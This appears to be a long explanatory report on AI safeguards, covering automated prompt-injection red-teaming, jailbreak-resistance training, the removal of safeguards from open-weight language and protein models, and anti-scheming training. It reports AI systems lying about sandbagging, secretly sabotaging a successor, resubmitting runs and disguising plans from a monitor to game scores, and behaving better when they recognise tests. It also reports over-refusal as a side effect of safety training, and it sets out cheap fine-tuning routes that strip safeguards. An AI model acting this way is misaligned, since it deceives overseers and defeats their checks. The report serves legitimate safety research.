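OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 public contest, with GPT-5.1, a model from that period, as the defender. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a summary that accompanied the paper. In the earlier retest of the twelve defences, humans had done better than the automated search, succeeding in every scenario of one comparison while the search succeeded in 69%. However, that human result pooled the efforts of hundreds of people, and part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to practise on the defender. Wallace and colleagues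 add that humans may still think of whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order something worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

Some of the people who worked on GPT-Red had also worked on the other projects. Christopher Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's lead authors, built one of the eight add-on defences for Gemini, a filter for odd-looking text. The best attack beat this filter more than 90% of the time. Milad Nasr advised the Gemini team and led the retest of the twelve defences before he worked on GPT-Red.

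### Attacks the model hasn't seen

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's figures for the model's resistance to prompt injection range from excellent to mediocre, depending on the test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | How often attacks succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, where the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions | 0.05% |
| An imitation-reasoning attack that had worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 | Under 10% |
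| GPT-Red with practice attempts, in the scenarios from the 2025 contest | Under 4% |
| Attacks written by humans for that contest | None |
| Strong attacks, kinds of task and tools that OpenAI had kept out of training | From 11% to nearly 50% |

The last row is the most relevant to unseen attacks. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how well they worked, trained the model on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for testing. It also left some sets of tasks out of the training, including all those involving coding agents. The rates make the model look worse than it probably is, because OpenAI chose some of the test attacks for their strength and warns that mistakes in the tests make a perfect score impossible. Even so, the model resisted more than half of the attacks in every category, which it could hardly have done by memorising its training examples.

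The human attacks are weak evidence because they are a fixed set, like those that misled the designers of the twelve defences. The other tests have a subtler problem because GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing. Shi and colleagues had acknowledged the same problem with Gemini, which they trained and tested using the same three attack methods. They said any protection against other methods was unquantifiable.

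OpenAI's earlier results are another reason for caution about GPT-5.6's robustness. OpenAI had already trained several earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, and GPT-Red still found working attacks on all of them up to GPT-5.5. Each model was harder to attack than the one before, but each had been trained against a weaker attacker than the next one it would face. Testing by an outside team with its own attacker, or by OpenAI with the next version of GPT-Red, would give a better idea of how robust GPT-5.6 is. OpenAI says that the training didn't affect the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, which answers one common objection to this kind of training.

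*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, used an attack method that had played no part in the training. The study ran repeated rounds of attack and retraining on four models. In each round, three other methods attacked the current model, and an automated system kept the successful attacks and tried different ways of training on them. It ran small trials first and gave only the most promising ones a full training run. A retrained model replaced the old one only if it was safer, still followed instructions and didn't refuse too many harmless requests. If no candidate qualified, the process stopped.

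Zheng and colleagues then tested the models with X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation and adjusts it to the model's replies. Its average success rate fell from 86% before the training to 31% after. The rates for the four retrained models ranged from 17% to 43%, while the lowest rate among the leading commercial models compared was 57%, for a version of GPT-5.6.

This is decent evidence that the gains extend beyond the attacks in the training data. In the Gemini work the main change was from one tool to another, while here the method of attack changed as well. But although X-Teaming adapts to the target model, it wasn't designed with this training in mind, so it is a weaker attack than those the twelve defences faced. A 31% success rate is also still high when an attacker can start unlimited conversations.

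### What it costs to attack

Defenders usually reply that a breakable safeguard can still be worth having. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be "solved", and says its goal is to keep increasing the effort an attack takes. Shi and colleagues make the same argument, and add that a more elaborate attack may be easier to detect.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave out the cost of an attack. They wanted to know whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker, and they don't consider a defence secure if an attacker can defeat it with a day on rented hardware. But they agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

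Making an attack more expensive to develop helps much more when the developer of the agent also responds quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs $10 to develop, works on 4% of the agents that read it, and earns the attacker $20 each time it works. An attacker who sends it to 10,000 people succeeds 400 times and earns $8,000, so raising the development cost to $1,000 would hardly discourage him. But if the agent's developer notices the attack and blocks it after 200 emails, the attacker succeeds only eight times and earns $160, so a development cost of $1,000 would make him lose money. This is a good argument for the kind of loop OpenAI runs for Atlas.

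The same calculation works out badly for someone with a valuable secret. An attacker who wants one particular company's merger plans will be willing to pay $1,000, or even $100,000, and may need to succeed only once. A low average success rate and a fast repair give that company little reassurance, and it would do better to limit what its agents can access.

Shi and colleagues want developers to combine both approaches by running a trained model inside a system like CaMeL. OpenAI comes close to asking Atlas users to do by hand what CaMeL does automatically. It advises them to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access, to read each confirmation request carefully, and to avoid telling the agent to go through their email and do whatever is needed.

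## Safeguards for open-weight models

When OpenAI trained its Atlas agent on newly found attacks, it could send the improved version to every user. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because it runs the model itself. If the same people had used an open-weight model, its developer would have had no conversations to check or accounts to ban.

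A developer can publish a content filter along with the weights, but users can switch it off. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends such filters because they prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users. Safeguards trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove. In the RAND interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team found it trivial and cheap to strip the safeguards from several capable open-weight models. She adds that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards a biological attack.

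Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In 2026, AISI found that two recent open models did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Keeping powerful models closed also has a drawback. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it.

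### Unlearning

Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal training because developers train a finished model until it can no longer answer harmful questions, not just until it declines them. If it worked, it would suit open-weight models very well, since users couldn't recover the removed knowledge.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning had really removed the knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and saved the model at eight stages of each. They also included one model published by other researchers, which gave them 65 models to attack. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing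 scores 25%.

Researchers attacked the models in 11 ways. Five used only prompts, and the other six were tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal activations. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, was especially effective.

| Model | WMDP-Bio score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
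| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The five methods left out of the table all scored between 64% and 71% after tampering. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 128 examples, less than a tenth of the 1,600 examples of biology text used for the unlearning. On six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. So few examples could hardly have retaught the model the biology. Most likely, the knowledge had stayed in the weights and unlearning had only made it harder to reach.

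TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, looks like an exception until one tries to talk to the model. Che and colleagues rated each method with a score that subtracts the damage to general ability from the knowledge removed:

$$S=\frac{\text{drop in WMDP-Bio score}-\text{drop in general ability}}{\text{original WMDP-Bio score}-\text{score from guessing}}$$

A perfect method scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0. Representation rerouting, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the unwanted subject, scored 0.96. TAR removed nearly as much knowledge but scored 0.09 because the model often struggled to write fluently. A model that has lost most of its abilities may be safe, but like a classifier that blocks everything, it isn't useful.

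The table also shows that testing with prompts alone can mislead. A tester who only prompted the rerouted model would have seen its score go from 26% to 28% and concluded that the method worked. Developers have made this mistake with real releases. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red teaming of the open-weight models Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

Tampering is also a useful test for closed models. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. To check this result, colleagues at AISI ran attacks that they kept secret from the researchers, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might achieve later.

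### Leaving the material out of training

If fine-tuning restores an ability so easily because the knowledge is still in the model, one remedy is to keep the model from ever learning that knowledge. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject from scratch, which should take much more data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with dangerous biology. The team included three of the people who had tested unlearning: Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal. Casper led the attacks on the new models. Stella Biderman had the original idea, and Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and training. Both were at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group with long experience of training open models. The testers' experience went mainly into the tests, and the team needed others who knew how to train a model from scratch.

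The filter starts with a list of suspicious terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents. A program searches every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of them and go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, which separates the worrying documents from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

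For their most strictly filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. All the models, including an unfiltered one, had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

They also had to repair the test after finding that someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. (Test-taking skill may therefore explain some of the recovery in Che and colleagues' experiments, but scores of 57% to 71% are too high for it to explain everything.) One of their stricter versions drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Another never shows the model the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered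 models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

In tampering tests, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could. Harmless fine-tuning can also undo safeguards, which matters because companies routinely adapt open models to their own documents. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, the family of methods that includes representation rerouting, but it restored none of the filtered knowledge.

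Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they write that 10,000 training steps is "not a very large amount" and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands more. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers suspect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

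### When the prompt supplies the facts

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and asked them with and without the summary in the prompt. With the summary, the models trained on filtered data answered about as well as the model trained on unfiltered data.

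This is a serious weakness now that models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the information by searching, so can the person using it, so the model adds little. That is true of looking up a single fact, but it's less convincing when the hard part is understanding a technical paper or combining several, where a capable model would help most.

Circuit breaking covers this gap fairly well. Models with circuit breaking often failed the questions even when the answer was in the prompt, and models with both defences were the most resistant across the range of attacks. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the summaries, no combination of defences withstood this combined attack.

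The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't help, and the filtered models often scored higher on the test as a result, possibly because the fake documents still made them familiar with the subject.

Filtering training data seems to work only for removing knowledge. Other researchers had removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, but that a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without special knowledge. They offer this as a guess, though it fits the results so far.

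### Filtering viruses out of protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters in these strings, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict words. It can then estimate which changes to a protein will preserve its function. That helps people who design drugs and vaccines, but it might also help someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some leave viral data out of training for safety.

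In October 2026, AISI researchers and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere published the most careful test so far of whether that works, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). AISI had helped to develop the approach, but none of these researchers had worked on *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of a widely used type, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their filters ranged from a narrow one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans to a broad one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. They also trained an unfiltered model of each size, so they could measure how much capability each filter removed and tell when an attacker had fully restored it.

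The filters reduced the abilities they were meant to reduce. In one test, a model ranked mutations by how much they damage a protein, and the researchers compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 experiments on viral proteins and made almost no difference across 186 experiments on other proteins.

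The filter's effect also grew with model size. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the gain was 0.23 either way. A developer using the filter could therefore build a larger model and get nearly all of the improvement on other proteins, but only about a third of the improvement on viral ones.

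However, the loss varied a lot around these averages. Most of it was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, because the unfiltered models had been best at those. In the mutation test on the largest model, Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a loss only for retroviruses. Someone worried about a particular virus can't assume that the filter has made the model worse at it.

In the 650-million-parameter model, the narrow filter removed only 0.11% of the training entries but had nearly two thirds of the effect of the broad filter, which removed 4.8%.

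The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out. This restored the lost performance almost completely at every model size. The table shows how much computation and money it took to restore the models' ability to fill in missing letters for the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations, and the dollar figures assume $4 an hour for a high-end AI chip.

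| Model size (parameters) | Computation to recover, in exaFLOPs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

AISI described the filter as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". That seems generous, since someone can remove the safeguard for less than $80. The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models, though a hundredfold increase would still bring it to only about $8,000.

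The filters may work better or worse than the study found. The researchers trained each model only once, for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, and their results suggest that longer training would have made the filters more effective. But they tried only one kind of attack, and others may require fewer resources. They also measured only what the models could predict about viruses, and nobody yet knows how much danger that ability poses.

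### Why the two results look so different

One study reports a safeguard that withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the other reports one that was broken for the price of a restaurant meal. Much of the difference comes from how far the researchers took their tests.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, that comes to

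$$6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(3.05\times10^{8})\approx 1.3\times10^{19}$$

or about 13 exaFLOPs. The largest protein model needed between 14 and 24. So O'Brien and colleagues ended their attack at about the point where the protein model might have been starting to recover fully. The protein researchers continued for about 1.3 billion tokens, four times as many.

O'Brien and colleagues say that their models in the language experiment resisted this much fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues cite it as the amount needed to undo the filter, at a cost of less than $100. Both descriptions could be fair if the knowledge came back gradually, but they give readers very different impressions.

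A data filter may also be harder to undo in a language model than in a protein model. The missing protein sequences are in public databases, already in the form the model trains on, whereas someone attacking a language model has to find suitable text and judge whether it is any good. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding data out of their estimate, which they say is reasonable for proteins but may not be for other kinds of model.

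Proteins may also have more in common with each other than scientific facts do. When the researchers fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its average correlation on viral proteins rose enough to close 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind. But training the filtered language models on unrelated text restored none of the excluded knowledge. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that biological models could contain signs of the excluded knowledge even before anyone fine-tuned them. Zora Che, who had led the tests of unlearning, also helped find these weaknesses in data filtering, the approach that followed it.

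Data filtering has a weakness in language models, though, because a user can put the missing facts in the prompt. The protein models in AISI's study don't work that way, but some others look up related sequences as they run, and filtering may be less effective for those.

Lack of expertise is becoming less of an obstacle for both kinds. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes how a person with no expertise in biology used an AI coding agent to undo the data filter of a published genetic model in one weekend. GovAI thinks the risk from this model is probably low, since better ones are already public.

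### No repairs after release

The tests of unlearning gave researchers a good reason to stop relying on it for open-weight models. They also provided a better measure of a safeguard, which is the amount of fine-tuning needed to remove it. AISI's measure, the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, is of little use for these models because a user can change the model instead of looking for the right prompt. *Deep Ignorance* showed a large improvement on the new measure, but the protein study showed how far safeguards still fall short.

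But a developer can't fix a weakness in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI fixed the weakness behind CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent for all users within one business day. If someone finds a way to undo an open model's filter, the developer can withdraw the model and release a safer one, but the old copies will still work. Rapid response, which Peng and colleagues proposed for jailbreaks, is impossible when the developer no longer controls the model.

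The resources an attack requires also matter less once someone has carried it out, because others can use the resulting model, just as they can reuse a published jailbreak. People already share models without their safeguards. The models in Che and colleagues' jailbreaking experiments included a public version of Llama 3 that someone had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

All the useful testing therefore has to happen before release. AISI's safeguards researchers rate two measures above the rest: filtering the training data, and audits in which testers have full access to the model and can fine-tune it as an attacker would. Fixing a problem found at this stage may still be expensive, because a developer whose filter missed something important may have to retrain the model from the start. Testing filters on small models first would help, but the protein study suggests that small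 models show less of a filter's effect than large ones.

If the audit goes badly, the developer can keep the weights private or release the model in stages. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Their results give some support for controlling data, since their models mostly had to be trained on a family of viruses to get good at filling in its proteins. It is probably too late to restrict the sequences of the viruses in their study, because they are already public, but the approach might still work for unpublished data.

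## Training out deception and other unwanted behaviour

Filters, fixed plans and gaps in the training data protect against attackers, such as criminals looking for a weapon or strangers hijacking someone's agent. Developers also want to stop a model from deceiving its users when there is no attacker. This is harder to test, because a model with evaluation awareness may behave well only until the test is over.

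In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, published joint work on training deception out of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. They used a measure of deception as a training target, then tried to find out whether the models had become more honest or only better at recognising tests.

### From a definition to a training target

Apollo Research worries mainly about scheming, which its *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) defines as covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. Apollo doesn't think current models are capable of the most worrying forms of scheming, so it and OpenAI measured something simpler, called covert action. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines this as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

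In one test, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in an earlier test. The instructions implied that nobody could read o3's reasoning and that the model would not be deployed if the sandbagging was discovered. In rare cases, o3 reasoned that it had obviously sandbagged and could safely lie, then reported that it had not sandbagged, although nobody had told it to lie.

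To train for honesty, the researchers wrote a set of principles no more than about a page long. The main principle forbids covert action and strategic deception, direct or indirect. Under the others, the model must report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and refuse openly if it can't comply. The principles also rule out excuses, such as claiming that the situation is new or that a lie would serve the greater good.

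In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about Apollo's side of the work, Hobbhahn (2025) explained that each core training task came with a rule the model had to break to finish the job. The right response was to decline and say why, but untrained models often broke the rule and hid it. A model could have earned full marks by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could finish without breaking the rule. They tested the tasks on one agent strictly instructed to be honest and another instructed to lie and cheat, to make sure the scores distinguished the two.

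OpenAI developed the training method, deliberative alignment. The researchers put the principles in the prompt, ran the model on the tasks, and kept the runs in which it acted honestly and gave the principles as its reason. They fine-tuned the model on those runs with the principles removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall them unaided. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning, basing the reward only on what it did.

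They kept the reasoning out of the reward because a model that earns rewards for honest-sounding reasoning may learn to produce it for the grader. They also needed the reasoning as evidence of why the model acted as it did. Hobbhahn acknowledges that the fine-tuning step still put some pressure on the reasoning.

OpenAI did most of the training. Apollo built training tasks and led the evaluations, so the evaluator also helped build the safeguard. Apollo had access to the models' hidden reasoning for about six months.

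### Before and after

The researchers tested the trained models on 26 evaluations comprising more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built the evaluations separately from the training tasks, using different methods. The training tasks covered one narrow type of covert action, while the evaluations also covered sabotage, sandbagging and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

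| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Runs in which the model's reasoning mentions being evaluated | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The figures for covert actions are deliberately conservative. Six people spent days reading the model's reasoning in every flagged run and counted only runs where the model clearly meant to deceive. Hobbhahn thinks a looser standard would roughly double the rates.

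A thirtyfold reduction, measured in situations unlike the training tasks, is very good by the usual standards of machine learning. But the remaining failures were clear-cut. In some, the model never mentioned the principles. In others, it cited the principle against lying and then lied. Very rarely, it made up a principle, for instance by claiming that the rules told it to lie.

The improvement was also much smaller on more realistic material. OpenAI has a set of conversations that represent real use of ChatGPT, including cases where the model may claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. On these, the training reduced deception by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two reductions aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI measures deception differently in this set. OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand why this reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the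 conversations look less like tests.

The researchers also tried the anti-scheming training on a version of o4-mini that they had first trained to secretly sabotage its successor. Sabotage became much rarer, and in some of the remaining cases the model announced that it was going to sabotage the successor, did so, and emailed people to let them know. But with more red teaming, the researchers still found cases of secret sabotage. They also had not trained the model to resist the anti-scheming training, which a real schemer might do.

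The effect also survived later training fairly well. After the anti-scheming training, the researchers trained o4-mini further, mostly in coding, with over 100 times as much computing power. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model cited the principles in 65.8% of runs, down from 81.5%, and began to treat them a little more like suggestions.

### Did the models recognise the tests?

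Either of two lessons from the training tasks would have carried over to the evaluations: to be honest, or to be honest whenever the situation looks like a test of honesty. The second lesson would be useless with real users. The models seem to have learned at least some of it, since the second row of the table shows that both mentioned being evaluated more often after the training than before.

To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. When they removed mentions of a test and had the model continue from there, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such mentions into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. So recognising a test makes o3 behave better, but leaves much of its behaviour unexplained.

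The rise in mentions of being evaluated could explain less than a fifth of the fall in covert actions for o3, and at most just over half for o4-mini. For o3, mentions rose by 2.2 percentage points while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. For o4-mini, the figures were 4.6 and 8.4 points. These limits are generous because they assume that the model would otherwise have acted covertly in every additional run where it mentioned being evaluated. However, they don't cover runs where the model recognised the evaluation without writing that down.

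A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose the trained o3 silently recognised every test, and that this had the same effect as in the first editing experiment, where covert actions were a little over half as common with the mentions as without them. Its rate would then have fallen from 13% to about 7%, but it actually fell to 0.4%. Hobbhahn also thinks recognition very likely can't explain the whole improvement. But the training may have changed how much recognising a test affects the model, and the calculation assumes it didn't. The model was rewarded for honesty only in artificial tasks, so it may have learned to be honest mainly in tasks of that kind.

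Apollo and OpenAI could not settle how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. Ordinary training also seems to be making the question harder to answer. During separate OpenAI training aimed only at greater capability, the share of runs in which the model mentioned evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. Hobbhahn said that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned evaluation 54% of the time by Apollo's strictest measure, and that he no longer knew how to interpret its scores.

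Evaluators have since begun to report signs that models recognise they are being tested, alongside their results. For example, AISI's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts how often models mention testing. Because this count misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it, other researchers have built a model that does this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that infers from cues in the prompt that it is being tested, but has been trained not to mention this in its reasoning. Since researchers know that this model recognises tests, they can use it to check whether their methods detect unspoken recognition.

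Apollo and OpenAI have also tried to measure the underlying motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right, which looked the same as seeking the coin until someone moved it. Similarly, a model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to do the job properly, as long as the grader rewards good work. The researchers separate the two by fine-tuning the model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Apollo Research reports finding that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models makes them more inclined to seek reward.

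### Why a test wears out

The difficulty isn't peculiar to deception. Any test becomes weaker evidence about a safeguard once somebody has used it to build that safeguard. A pass is good evidence only if a bad model would probably have failed, as the formula for updating odds makes clear:

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{dishonest}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{dishonest})}$$

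Suppose you think a model is as likely to be honest as dishonest. An honest model always passes your test, and a dishonest one passes one time in ten. If the model passes, the odds that it is honest rise to ten to one. Now suppose its developer has trained it on your test. The training may have made it honest or taught it to recognise the test. If it can recognise the test, a dishonest model might pass nine times in ten. A pass then raises the odds only to ten to nine, even though the model's score has improved.

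A developer can cause the same problem without training on the test, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. A model may also learn about tests by reading about them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed made models score as safer, although they never mentioned being tested.

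The usual remedy is a held-out test, and the 26 evaluations served as one. Both organisations had access to the training and test data, so the separation was between groups of researchers. If OpenAI uses these evaluations to choose its next training method, they will no longer be held out, and someone will have to build new ones.

### Automated researchers

If a good test can guide the building of a safeguard, a computer might be able to build it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that, with very little human help, fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as political bias. In a larger study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour.

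They chose widely studied failures that a deployed model could plausibly show, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Each failure had to have several public benchmarks (standard tests with a score), and they read examples from each benchmark to check that it measured the right thing. They paired each failure with a small open-weight model, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

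For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, write a short paper describing it, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and submit it for scoring. The agents shared their results and code so they could build on each other's work. They had to write the paper before they knew the score and could not revise it to suit the result.

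The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that the new method closes:

$$c=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

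### Checks for overfitting and side effects

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but could not see the test questions. Before each method ran, a monitoring model read its code and rejected the method if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also held out one benchmark for each failure, which tested for the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The model trained with the leading method did better than the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks.

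The researchers then used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, which they acknowledge made those benchmarks slightly less independent. For a final test they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and another grades the result from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

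The improvement in Petri scores varied a lot, however. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception, the winning method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but lowered the Petri score only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to a perfect 1. Petri is a harsher test because it grades the worst moment in each conversation. Still, a method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well in Petri as the winner, so the later gains on the benchmarks may have brought very little improvement beyond them. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, and they treat this as an open question.

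To look for side effects, the researchers tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and disqualified a method only if the loss was too large to be chance. With a few hundred questions per test, that meant about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. No single fall was large enough to rule out chance, but if the training had no effect and the ten runs were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. Anthropic's statement in its summary that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities is therefore too strong. The paper itself claims only that the check rules out a collapse in capabilities.

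Refusing too much was a bigger problem. In two longer experiments, on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents worked on all ten of a slightly different set of failures at once, and had to avoid making the model refuse harmless requests more often. On the smaller model, the best method that passed this check scored 21.6. Another method scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten failures, but it failed the check. Of the 73 methods rejected in that experiment, 69 had made the model refuse too much. Without the check, an agent would probably have chosen one of them.

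Chen and colleagues also found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which they excluded. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, they imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Only resubmitting ever worked, and only one resubmission reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

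### Against 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had all worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

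The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's summary highlights scores on deception of 85% for the agents and 20% for humans, but the first figure is an average of the final results of whole searches and the second is the average for six human researchers. Comparing the agents' best method with the best human idea, Anthropic puts the agents' lead on deception at 20%.

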